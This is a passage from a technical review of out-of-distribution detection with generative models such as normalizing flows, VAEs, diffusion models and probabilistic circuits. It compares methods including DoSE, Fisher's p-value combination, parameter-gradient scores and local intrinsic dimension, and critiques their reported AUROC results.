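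SITN still flags some simple ID images as OOD because large areas of constant background remain visible in the latent vector, where the Anderson–Darling statistic detects them. Bomatter and colleagues attribute this to the network architecture. Many SVHN images also have plain backgrounds, so some of SITN's success on that dataset may depend on the same defect. If so, a better flow could make those images harder to detect.

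### The path from data to noise

A continuous flow moves an input along a path to its latent vector. SITN uses only the end of that path. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) also use the path itself, and they score one part of an input while treating the rest as context. They apply this to speech, using a recording and the intended words to judge whether the speaker pronounced each sound correctly.

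One method of scoring a single sound runs the whole recording through F5-TTS, a continuous-flow speech generator, and isolates the coordinates that belong to that sound. To get a likelihood for the sound, it adds up only the expansion and compression in those coordinates. The usual random estimate of the trace makes this easy, because the random vector can be set to zero in all other coordinates.

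Two further scores measure how straight the path is. Flow matching encourages straight paths for training data, so a bent path may indicate an unfamiliar input. One score divides the straight-line distance between the ends of the path by the length travelled. The other averages the cosine of the angle between the displacement so far and the total displacement. Each score also has a relative version, which compares its value with the value under a second condition, such as different contextual information. On recordings of 78 children, the AUROCs were:

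| Score | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the sound | 0.641 | 0.668 |
| Latent density | 0.545 | 0.596 |
| Typicality of latent length | 0.578 | 0.391 |
| Distance divided by path length | 0.525 | 0.701 |
| Cosine with the straight line | 0.516 | 0.738 |

Among the absolute scores, the likelihood is clearly better than the latent density, so the expansion along the path, which corresponds to the log-determinant, adds useful information here. The two straightness scores are almost useless in absolute form but the best of the five in relative form, possibly because some sounds have more curved paths than others even when pronounced correctly, and the comparison removes this variation. The typicality score gets worse in relative form and becomes misleading.

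This task differs from detecting unfamiliar images because the detector receives the intended words, which specify what the recording should contain. Cao and colleagues tested no other application. A detector built on speech recognition did far better on the same recordings, with an AUROC of 0.915.

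## Scoring several statistics together

Morningstar and colleagues designed DoSE (density of states estimation) to use several statistics from one model without any OOD examples. In statistical physics, the density of states describes how many configurations of a system share a given property, such as energy. DoSE similarly estimates how common each value of a statistic is among the training inputs. The method appeared as a preprint in 2020 and at the AISTATS conference in 2021.

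### The DoSE algorithm

The developer sets aside 10% of the training data, trains a model on the rest and computes the chosen statistics for every training input. For a VAE, Morningstar and colleagues use five statistics: the rate, its two parts (the posterior entropy and the cross-entropy with the prior), the distortion, and a 16-sample estimate of the log-likelihood. For Glow, they use the log-likelihood, the latent density term and the log-determinant term.

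The method has two versions. DoSE-KDE fits a separate kernel density estimate $\hat f_j$ to the training values of each statistic $T_j$, and scores an input by

$$\text{DoSE}_{\text{KDE}}(x)=\sum_j\log\hat f_j\big(T_j(x)\big)$$

where a low score is suspicious. One formula in the preprint's appendix leaves out the logarithm, but the description of the algorithm includes it. It matters, because in a sum of plain densities one very typical statistic could outweigh several atypical ones. DoSE-SVM instead treats the statistics as a single vector. It first rescales them with principal component analysis, so that the resulting components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and then fits a one-class support vector machine.

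The developer sets the threshold by choosing how many of the held-out inputs to reject. This works only if the model treats held-out inputs like training inputs, so the algorithm checks that the two sets get similar scores. Both the VAEs and the Glows initially failed this check because they had memorised their training data. Penalising large weights in the Glows, and training the VAEs with the decreasing $\beta$ schedule described earlier, reduced the mismatch to about 1% for most models. Bomatter and Gouk's 2026 benchmark on brain recordings avoided the problem by fitting the densities to held-out data instead.

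### A bound that could not choose between statistics

Morningstar and colleagues first looked for a way to pick the best statistic using ID data alone. Let $p$ be the true distribution with entropy $H(p)$, and let $q$ be any density used to judge inputs. For a batch of $s$ inputs, define

$$Y=-\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^s\log q(X_i)-H(p)$$

and call the batch atypical if $|Y|>\epsilon$. Their theorem limits how often this happens to ID data:

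$$P(\text{atypical})\,\epsilon^2\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)^2+\frac1s\mathrm{Var}_p[\log q(X)]$$

The proof applies Markov's inequality to $Y^2$, which gives $P(|Y|>\epsilon)\,\epsilon^2\le\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$. The right-hand side is the squared mean of $Y$ plus its variance. The mean is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, the cross-entropy of $p$ and $q$ minus the entropy of $p$. The inputs are independent, so the variance is $\mathrm{Var}_p[\log q(X)]/s$.

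Maximum likelihood training reduces the KL term but ignores the variance term, which matters most for single inputs, where $s=1$. Morningstar and colleagues think this explains why a density trained that way makes a poor detector. They estimated the bound for each statistic, using the density fitted to that statistic as $q$ and the average training negative log-likelihood in place of the unknown entropy. The estimates were too similar to identify the most informative statistic, so the researchers combined several.

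The bound was probably unsuitable because it measures how often ID inputs look atypical and does not depend on OOD inputs. For example, suppose $p=\mathcal N(0,1)$ and $s=1$. The right-hand side is 0.5 when $q=p$, but falls to 0.10 when $q=\mathcal N(0,3)$, a worse model whose variance is three times too large. Yet both densities rank inputs by their distance from zero, so their likelihoods carry the same information.

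Another problem with applying the bound to individual statistics is that the result depends on their units. The theorem requires a density over inputs, but DoSE fits densities over the values of a statistic. Multiplying a statistic by ten lowers its fitted log-density by 2.3 nats everywhere, which changes the estimated bound but not how well the statistic separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs.

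### Results on images

Morningstar and colleagues trained five VAEs each on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and five Glows each on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA. They applied the competing scores to the same models, apart from the extra background models that the likelihood ratio needs. A selection of the AUROCs:

| Dataset pair | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE-KDE | DoSE-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
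| CelebA to CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| CIFAR-10 to ImageNet32 | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| MNIST to mirrored MNIST | 0.839 | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.812 |

The CelebA to CIFAR-10 row is the most persuasive, because reversing the likelihood would give only 0.596 there. On CIFAR-10 to SVHN, DoSE does only slightly better than a reversed likelihood would. On CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, no combination of these statistics helps much.

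The likelihood wins in the last two rows. Its average rank across all the pairs was also better than typicality's (2.2 against 2.7), although it did far worse on the hard pairs. Both versions of DoSE averaged 1.2, WAIC 3.06 and the likelihood ratio 4.19. The preprint's discussion gives WAIC's AUROC on CIFAR-10 to SVHN as 0.06, but the results table gives 0.143, and 0.06 appears to be the likelihood's figure.

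On the hard pairs, all five single-model runs of DoSE-KDE beat all five runs of every competitor. If the ten runs in each comparison were ranked at random, DoSE-KDE's five would all come first once in 252 times. The result is unlikely to be an accident of training, but five runs on the same images are little evidence about other data. The experiments show that the set of statistics beats the likelihood, but not which statistic is responsible, because they do not test each one alone under the same kernel density.

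The likelihood's AUROC on CelebA depends strongly on how the images are resized. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, shrank the images in three ways and scored them with the same CIFAR-10 Glow. The AUROC was 0.534 with bilinear interpolation, 0.756 with Lanczos and 0.936 with nearest-neighbour, which keeps the images sharpest. Morningstar and colleagues' 0.914 is close to the nearest-neighbour result, so their detectors may have been partly detecting traces of resizing.

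Another DoSE result, with Glow trained on CelebA, supports the same conclusion. DoSE-KDE scored 0.945 and DoSE-SVM 0.985 at detecting mirror images of the test faces, while the likelihood scored 0.600. Mirrored faces look ordinary, so the statistics evidently respond to some left-right asymmetry in the images that has little to do with faces.

### Dependent, useless and adversarial statistics

Glow's log-likelihood is the sum of its other two statistics, so any two of the three determine the third. Similarly, the VAE's rate is its cross-entropy minus its posterior entropy. DoSE-KDE adds log-densities as if the statistics were independent, so it counts some evidence twice.

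A Gaussian example shows the effect. Let $a$ and $b$ be the centred latent density and log-determinant terms, and suppose that they are independent with unit variance for ID inputs. The likelihood $a+b$ then has variance 2. Apart from constants, DoSE-KDE's score is minus half of

$$a^2+b^2+\frac{(a+b)^2}{2}=(a+b)^2+\frac{(a-b)^2}{2}$$

A correct joint density would put a weight of ½ on both squares on the right. Including the likelihood as a third statistic doubles the weight on changes in the sum. This helps when the two terms move together and hurts when they move in opposite directions, the case DoSE was meant to handle.

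Correlation between the two terms causes a different failure. Suppose their correlation among ID inputs is 0.9, and an OOD input has $a=1.5$ and $b=-1.5$. Each value is only 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, and the likelihood is exactly average, so DoSE-KDE does not flag the input. But the difference $a-b$ is 6.7 standard deviations from its mean. DoSE-SVM can detect such an input because it rescales the statistics jointly. This may be why it did so much better than DoSE-KDE on CelebA to CIFAR-10, where most of the shift in the two terms leaves the likelihood unchanged.

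The rescaling can also amplify rounding error. Three statistics that obey an exact linear relation vary in only two directions. If the software keeps all three components, it scales up the rounding error in the third to match the variance of the other two. The support vector machine then receives two real statistics and one that is mostly noise.

Morningstar and colleagues tested how much uninformative statistics hurt DoSE, with FashionMNIST as the ID data and MNIST as the OOD data. They first added artificial statistics drawn from the same standard Gaussian for ID and OOD images. Adding 10,000 of these lowered the AUROC by about 0.01, and adding at least 300,000 lowered it by 0.04. They then tried adversarial statistics, for which every OOD image had the most typical value possible. About 100 of these caused a noticeable decline in DoSE-KDE, and about 20 did in DoSE-SVM. DoSE fell below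 its competitors with roughly 300.

The contrast arises because useless statistics only add noise, which grows with the square root of their number, whereas adversarial statistics shift the average gap between ID and OOD scores in the wrong direction by half a nat each.

Morningstar and colleagues are too optimistic when they infer that there may be no strong need to choose statistics carefully. Ten thousand useless statistics add noise with a standard deviation of about 70 nats to every score. For the AUROC to stay high despite this noise, the original scores of MNIST and FashionMNIST images must typically have differed by more than 200 nats. Gaussian kernels easily produce such gaps, because the log-density falls with the square of the distance from the nearest training values. The scores have no such gap on CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, where a rough normal approximation suggests that ten useless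 statistics would lower DoSE-KDE's AUROC from 0.569 to about 0.54.

### Leaving the likelihood out

A set of statistics need not include the likelihood at all. Ahmadian and Lindsten, in *Likelihood-free Out-of-Distribution Detection with Invertible Generative Models*, developed a detector at about the same time as DoSE that also fits a one-class support vector machine to a few numbers from a flow. Their starting point is the probability that a flow gives to a whole region $R$ of similar images, such as all pictures of cats:

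$$P(R)=\int_R p(z(x))\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|dx$$

A region can have high density everywhere but low probability if its volume is very small. Plain images have few ways to vary, so they should come from small regions. Nobody can measure the volume of the region around a single image, so Ahmadian and Lindsten use the image's compressed file size as a stand-in.

Their main detector pairs file size (with the compressor FLIF) with the latent density. Osada and colleagues' mixture model, described earlier, uses nearly the same pair. A second version, which also works on data other than images, replaces file size with a cheap summary of the Jacobian $J$ of the flow. It adds up each column of the matrix and averages the absolute values of the sums. The AUROCs, with DoSE-SVM computed on the same flows, were:

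| Flow and dataset pair | Latent density, file size | Latent density, Jacobian sums | DoSE-SVM | Typicality | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iResNet, FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| ResFlow, CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

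Dropping the likelihood doesn't worsen detection here, and it saves time in flows that have to approximate the log-determinant. In ResFlow, the likelihood took 378 milliseconds to compute and the Jacobian sums took 20. Glow's log-determinant is already quick to compute, so dropping the likelihood saves no time there.

In an ablation on Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, file size alone reached 0.88 once the support vector machine had learned its usual range. Latent density alone reached 0.64, and the two together reached 0.96. Adding the Jacobian sums as a third statistic lowered the score slightly to 0.95, which Ahmadian and Lindsten attribute to mild overfitting. Most of the success on this pair therefore comes from file size, which any compressor can measure without a generative model, but the flow does improve the result.

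### Combining p-values

A second-stage density assumes nothing about which values of a statistic are suspicious. Bergamin and colleagues argue that this throws away knowledge when the developer has statistics that should only ever be too high. They use the typicality statistic and Rao's score statistic, a classical measure of how strongly an input pulls on the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$S(x)=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)^\top\,I(\theta)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)$$

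Moving the parameters along the gradient makes $x$ more likely. The Fisher information matrix, $I(\theta)$, rescales the gradient by its usual size and spread. A full matrix is impractical for a network with millions of parameters, so the method uses only its diagonal.

They convert each statistic to a p-value $p_j$, the proportion of held-out ID inputs with a higher value, and combine the p-values by a method of the statistician Ronald Fisher:

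$$X^2=-2\sum_{j=1}^k\ln p_j$$

If the $k$ statistics are independent, $X^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom for ID inputs, so it can be converted into a single p-value. An input that is moderately unusual on two statistics gets a smaller combined p-value than one that is equally unusual on only one of them. For example, two p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.017, while 0.05 and 0.5 combine to 0.12.

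Bergamin and colleagues use a Gaussian model with an adjustable mean to argue that typicality and the score statistic complement each other. Suppose OOD inputs look like Gaussian samples with every coordinate made positive. They have the same lengths as ordinary samples, so typicality doesn't detect them. But for a batch of two, the score statistic depends on the length of the vectors' sum, and it rises by about 64% because positive coordinates add up instead of partly cancelling. An input exactly at the mean has a score statistic of zero, so a test that flags only high values accepts it, but typicality flags it.

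The example is weaker for single inputs, because both statistics in this model then depend only on the input's distance from the mean, so combining them adds no information. The score statistic also misses an input at the mean only when the test flags just large values. A two-sided test would catch it, since a value of zero is extremely unusual in high dimensions. The two statistics do seem to differ in deep models, where their correlation was −0.014 on FashionMNIST with a PixelCNN++.

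Bergamin and colleagues also fitted kernel densities to the same two statistics, as DoSE-KDE does, and compared the results with Fisher's method. Fisher's method did better for all five models on CIFAR-10 to SVHN and for three of the five on FashionMNIST to MNIST, mostly by small margins. With either method, adding a weak statistic can give a lower AUROC than using the stronger one alone. For one Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, the score statistic alone had an AUROC of 0.911 and typicality alone had 0.481, while Fisher's method gave 0.860 and the kernel densities 0.890.

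In a further experiment, they reran DoSE with its original statistics on their own models:

| Model and dataset pair | Typicality | Score statistic | Fisher's method | Original DoSE statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.862 | 0.766 | 0.861 | 0.782 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 0.551 | 0.569 | 0.578 | 0.570 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.883 | 0.835 | 0.902 | 0.966 |
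| Glow, FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.699 | 0.875 | 0.884 | 0.957 |
| Hierarchical VAE, CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.868 | 0.734 | 0.860 | 0.882 |
| Hierarchical VAE, FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.488 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.976 |

On the pair in the first row, the likelihood and typicality AUROCs of Bergamin and colleagues' Glow were within 0.01 of those that Morningstar and colleagues measured. Adding the likelihood's two separate terms raised the AUROC to 0.973 for Morningstar and colleagues, but Bergamin and colleagues got only 0.782, below typicality alone. Bomatter and colleagues later found almost no gain over typicality with a continuous flow. Differences in how the flows divide the likelihood between its two terms could explain the different results. The second stage may matter too, because Ahmadian and Lindsten's rerun with a support vector machine reached 0.95, close to the original 0.955.

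Detection results can differ even between saved versions of a model from the same training run. Bergamin and colleagues compared two versions of a CIFAR-10 Glow that fitted held-out images equally well, at 3.62 bits per dimension. On SVHN, the score statistic's AUROC was 0.794 for one and 0.689 for the other. The AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.828 with Fisher's method, and from 0.851 to 0.782 with kernel densities on the same two statistics.

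Besides ranking inputs, p-values let a developer search a large collection for outliers while limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged inputs. For $n$ inputs and a target rate $\alpha$, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/n$, and flags those $k$ inputs. It worked well for a model trained on FashionMNIST. For a CIFAR-10 model with targets below 0.2, it flagged only five images, all of them ID, because the statistic's most extreme values belonged to ID inputs, a problem no correction can fix.

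### Likelihoods for parts of an input

Some models allow the likelihood to be split into many more than two or three terms. A probabilistic circuit, for example, is a generative model built as a network of simple distributions. Each input node models one variable, product nodes multiply the probabilities of separate groups of variables, and sum nodes take weighted averages. The last node gives the likelihood of the whole input, and every other node gives the likelihood of some part of it.

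Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep a whole vector $L(x)$ of these node likelihoods. They test batches of $T$ inputs by comparing the average vector with its expected value $\mu_P$ under the model:

$$\Delta_T=\left\|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^TL(x_t)-\mu_P\right\|$$

If the batch comes from the model's distribution, the average of $\Delta_T^2$ is $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_P)/T$, where $\Sigma_P$ is the covariance matrix of $L(x)$. A normal approximation to $\Delta_T^2$ then gives the threshold

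$$\tau_\alpha\approx\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_P)}{T}+\frac{z_{1-\alpha}}{T}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_P^2)}}$$

with $z_{1-\alpha}$ a quantile of the standard Gaussian. For suitably structured circuits, the developer can compute $\mu_P$ and $\Sigma_P$ exactly from the trained model, so the test needs no held-out data.

On five tabular datasets, Bhumika K and colleagues trained on one class and treated each of the others as OOD. These are the proportions of OOD batches detected, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%:

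| Batch size | Node likelihoods | Whole-input likelihood | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 0.716 | 0.276 | 0.352 |
| 100 | 0.987 | 0.542 | 0.608 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.774 | 0.851 |

The method is useless here with single inputs but far ahead with batches of ten. The same reversal occurs on shrunken MNIST digits. Typicality detects 62% of single OOD images and the node likelihoods detect 42%, but with batches of ten the node likelihoods detect 99.7%. The size of the lead is uncertain, because for batches of ten tabular inputs the paper reports a detection rate of 0.716 in its main results but only 0.369 in its comparison of node types, apparently with the same choice of nodes.

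The test must depend mainly on nodes that cover one or a few variables, because the vector contains raw probabilities, which shrink rapidly as a node covers more variables. For example, forty variables with a probability of ½ each have a joint probability of about $10^{-12}$, which adds almost nothing to a Euclidean distance. These results therefore don't necessarily favour likelihoods of large parts of an input. Maximum mean discrepancy, a general two-sample test that uses no likelihoods, did almost as well, with detection rates of 0.681 for batches of ten and 0.979 for batches of 100.

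Using more nodes did not always improve detection, either. With batches of 50, input and sum nodes together detected 84% of OOD batches, but adding the product nodes lowered this to 62%. Bhumika K and colleagues do not determine why. Unlike DoSE-SVM, their distance does not rescale the statistics or remove correlations, so noisy or redundant statistics can outweigh the rest.

A test calibrated exactly to the model can also raise too many false alarms on real data. On batches of 1,000 real ID inputs from the tables, the false-alarm rate was 18% for the node likelihoods and 75% for typicality, instead of the intended 5%. On full-size MNIST digits, which are harder to model accurately, the node likelihoods falsely flagged 82% of ID batches of 1,000.

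## Gradients and local dimension around an input

A likelihood is a density at a single point. How often a model generates similar inputs also depends on how far the high density extends around that point, and several statistics are meant to measure this extent.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) uses a three-dimensional example to show how a density peak can contain almost no probability. Suppose a model puts all but one-millionth of its probability on a thin sheet, with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and $10^{-9}$ in the third, and the rest on a distant thread, with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and $10^{-9}$ in the other two. The density at the centre of the thread is 1,000 times the density at the centre of the sheet, but only one sample in a million comes from the thread.

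In high dimensions, the narrowing need not be so extreme. A component that is half as wide as another in 100 directions gains a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, in peak density. This could explain how a flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers high likelihoods without generating any.

### Gradients with respect to the input

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed detecting such peaks by the norm of the log-density's gradient:

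$$\left\|\frac{\partial\log p(x)}{\partial x}\right\|_2$$

They reason that the density should change quickly around a high-likelihood input outside the typical set, so they flag inputs with a large norm.

The argument fails at the top of a smooth peak, where the gradient is zero. It also fails on the earlier example of two 100-dimensional Gaussians. Under the model $\mathcal N(0,I)$, the gradient norm is the distance from the origin, which is about 10 for ID inputs and 5 for OOD inputs. The OOD inputs therefore look less suspicious than the ID inputs, as they do under the likelihood.

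For an ordinary Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were:

| OOD data | Likelihood | Likelihood, reversed | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| CelebA | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Interpolated CIFAR-10 images | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

On the first two datasets, the gradient norm does no better than the likelihood with its sign flipped. Unlike the flipped likelihood, it also detects random noise (0.99), which the original likelihood detects perfectly. Grathwohl and colleagues could not compute the score on constant images, which tend to have very high likelihoods, because of numerical problems.

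The result on SVHN is also fragile. In a second Glow trained with class labels, the likelihood's AUROC hardly changed (0.07), but the gradient norm's fell to 0.47. The gradient norm worked better on their own energy-based model, a classifier trained to give unnormalised densities as well as labels. It reached 0.83 on SVHN and 0.82 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.67 on both for the likelihood.

Kamkari and colleagues repeated the test with neural spline flows, whose coupling layers use more flexible functions than Glow's. The gradient norm scored 0.722 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN, but 0.200 on SVHN to CIFAR-10 and 0.080 on SVHN to CelebA. Like the likelihood, the gradient norm can be higher or lower on out-of-distribution data depending on the datasets, so it can't replace the likelihood under a one-sided rule.

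### Gradients with respect to the parameters

Other detectors, including Bergamin and colleagues' score statistic, use the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, $g(x)=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)$, in the hope that it is larger for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. Training brings the average gradient over the training data close to zero, but it does not guarantee that familiar inputs have small gradients, because large gradients can cancel in the average.

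These gradients do not depend on how the data are represented. Changing coordinates adds a volume term to the log-likelihood, but that term does not involve $\theta$, so its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is zero. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* and extend it to the ELBO. The gradient therefore satisfies Le Lan and Dinh's principle, which the likelihood violates.

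Their colour experiment shows that the violation can be large. Converting 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value changed their likelihoods by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, regardless of the model. The average difference in likelihood between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow was only about 1.1 bits per dimension. A model retrained on the converted images could still have different gradients, because its architecture would process the new values differently.

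The length of the gradient depends on how the model is parameterized. Suppose two inputs have gradients $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$, with lengths 3.2 and 2.2. Measuring the second parameter in units three times as large leaves the model unchanged, but the gradients become $(3,3)$ and $(1,6)$, with lengths 4.2 and 6.1, so the second input now has the longer gradient.

The Fisher information metric removes this dependence. It replaces the squared length with the score statistic, $\|g\|_F^2=g^\top F^{-1}g$, where $F=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[g(y)\,g(y)^\top]$ is the Fisher information matrix. A small parameter change $\delta$ raises the input's log-likelihood by about $g^\top\delta$, and the KL divergence between the old and new models is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$. The increase minus the divergence is greatest at $\delta=F^{-1}g$, where it equals half of $\|g\|_F^2$. The score statistic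 is therefore similar to likelihood regret. It measures how much refitting the model could raise the input's log-likelihood, with a penalty for changing the model's distribution.

Dauncey and colleagues calculate that the full matrix $F$ would take about 7,700 terabytes to store for their Glow, which has 44 million parameters. They approximate it layer by layer:

1. Compute the gradient for each layer $j$ and its squared length $f_j$.
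2. Fit a normal distribution to $\log f_j$ on held-out ID data.
3. For a new input, add up the negative log-densities of all the $\log f_j$. A high total is suspicious.

This treats each layer's part of $F$ as a multiple of the identity matrix. The multiple need not be known, because it shifts $\log f_j$ by the same amount for every input. Working by layer also keeps a few layers from dominating the overall length, since gradient sizes differ by orders of magnitude between layers.

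The evidence for the identity approximation is that, in small samples of the matrix, diagonal entries were about five times as large as off-diagonal ones. This is weak support, because a layer with thousands of weights has thousands of off-diagonal entries in each row, which together could outweigh the diagonal entry. The method is easier to justify as a second-stage density over many statistics, one for each of Glow's 1,353 layers. Neighbouring layers have strongly correlated gradients, so the method counts some evidence more than once, as DoSE-KDE does.

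Dauncey and colleagues compared the method only with a typicality rule on the likelihood. They used all 20 pairs of five datasets: SVHN, CelebA, CIFAR-10, ImageNet32 and GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs. The average AUROCs were:

| Model | Images per batch | Typicality | Layer-wise gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 1 | 0.726 | 0.852 |
| Glow | 5 | 0.845 | 0.969 |
| Diffusion model | 1 | 0.704 | 0.726 |
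| Diffusion model | 5 | 0.813 | 0.879 |
| VAE | 1 | 0.500 | 0.542 |

For the diffusion model, both methods used one step of the likelihood bound, because computing the whole bound takes about a minute per image. The paper's five-image results for the VAE are identical to those for the diffusion model, which must be a copying error.

With single images, the gradients scored higher than typicality on 17 of Glow's 20 pairs. The score rose most on GTSRB to SVHN, from 0.347 to 0.986, but only from 0.860 to 0.875 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN. On ImageNet32 to CelebA, the gradients scored 0.300, so faces usually had more typical gradients than ImageNet32's own test images. A version with a one-class support vector machine scored 0.819 on FashionMNIST to MNIST using Glow, well below the score of Serrà and colleagues' best file-size correction.

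On Glow, detectors that use layer-wise gradients usually outperform those that use the likelihood's value. On the VAE, gradient-based detection is barely better than chance. Dauncey and colleagues attribute this to the VAE's poor fit, which was also visible in its samples.

A later experiment makes that explanation less convincing. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (Montazeran and Köthe, 2025) applied the same method to Glows whose training was stopped early. These models mostly matched or beat fully trained ones, so the method doesn't require a model that generates good images. Part of the VAE's problem might instead be that it has far fewer layers, only 48.

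Montazeran and Köthe also found that with longer training, the gap between ID and OOD gradients kept growing for ImageNet32, beyond what detection needed, but shrank for simpler data such as SVHN until the two groups overlapped. Early stopping saves computation, but a developer without OOD data cannot tell when the gap is widest. The result also weakens the original intuition, since a partly trained model has not reached the point where its average gradient should be close to zero.

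### Local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues measure the extent of a high-density region more directly, using the local intrinsic dimension, which counts independent directions of variation around a single input instead of across a whole dataset. *SupLID* (2025), which uses it to detect unfamiliar content in image segmentation, explains the idea by noting that multiplying the radius of a $d$-dimensional ball by $r$ multiplies its volume by $r^d$. In the example of the sheet and the thread, doubling the radius of a small ball multiplies the probability inside it by about 4 on the sheet and 2 on the thread. If two inputs have equal density, the one with the lower dimension should have less probability around it.

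Local dimension depends on scale. At distances below $10^{-9}$, both the sheet and the thread are three-dimensional. Estimating local dimension therefore requires choosing which directions are too narrow to count.

For a flow, the estimator uses the Jacobian $J=\partial x/\partial z$ of the map from latent space to data space. Its singular values $s_1,\dots,s_D$ say how far the map stretches a tiny latent ball in each of $D$ perpendicular directions. The estimated dimension is the number of values above a threshold $\tau$:

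$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=\big|\{i:s_i(x)>\tau\}\big|$$

The log-determinant term depends on the same singular values, but it does not determine how many of them exceed a threshold. For example, the singular values $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(100,100,0.01,0.01)$ have the same product, but a threshold of 0.1 gives a local dimension of 4 for the first set and 2 for the second.

Kamkari and colleagues choose the threshold $\tau$ using training data alone. They estimate the average dimension of the training set by local principal component analysis, which counts the main directions of variation among neighbouring images. They then adjust $\tau$ until the flow's average dimension estimate on 80 training images matches that value. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, the calibrated threshold gave an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.730 and 0.737 for two fixed thresholds.

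### Dimension and likelihood together

The detector uses two thresholds. It flags an input if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its dimension is low. These are the AUROCs for neural spline flows:

| Dataset pair | Likelihood | Dimension | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| MNIST to FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
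| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.014 | 0.987 |

Local dimension can't replace the likelihood, because it fails wherever the likelihood works. Kim and Yoon class it with compressed file size as a measure of an input's complexity, which fits this pattern. Used together, local dimension and the likelihood detect out-of-distribution inputs in both directions.

The last column is a best case, however, because Kamkari and colleagues used OOD data to choose the thresholds. For each false-alarm rate, they took the pair that detected the most OOD images. Apart from small numerical errors, the combination therefore cannot score below the likelihood, since the thresholds can be set to ignore dimension. In all four rows, it only equals the better of the two statistics.

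A developer who doesn't know which statistic will work may lose only a modest share of detections by using both. Suppose local dimension is normally distributed with equal variance for in-distribution and OOD inputs, and has an AUROC of 0.936. At a 5% false alarm rate, it detects 69% of OOD inputs. If the developer allots half of those false alarms to the likelihood, the two tests together still detect at least 58%, even if the likelihood contributes nothing.

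It is harder to say how much local dimension adds to a likelihood rule that flags both high and low values. With thresholds chosen in the same favourable way, such a rule would score at least as well as the better of the likelihood and its reverse. The comparison below includes EMNIST, a large set of handwritten characters.

| Dataset pair | Likelihood or its reverse | Likelihood and dimension |
|---|---|---|
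| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.937 | 0.936 |
| FashionMNIST to Omniglot | 0.915 | 0.864 |
| CelebA to SVHN | 0.854 | 0.949 |
| EMNIST to MNIST | 0.540 | 0.806 |
| EMNIST to Omniglot | 0.611 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.609 | 0.655 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 |

For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, local dimension mainly helps by indicating whether high or low likelihood marks an input as out-of-distribution. The EMNIST rows are better evidence that dimension contains information the likelihood lacks, though a two-sided likelihood rule might score above the minimum shown. Neither statistic helps much with CIFAR-100.

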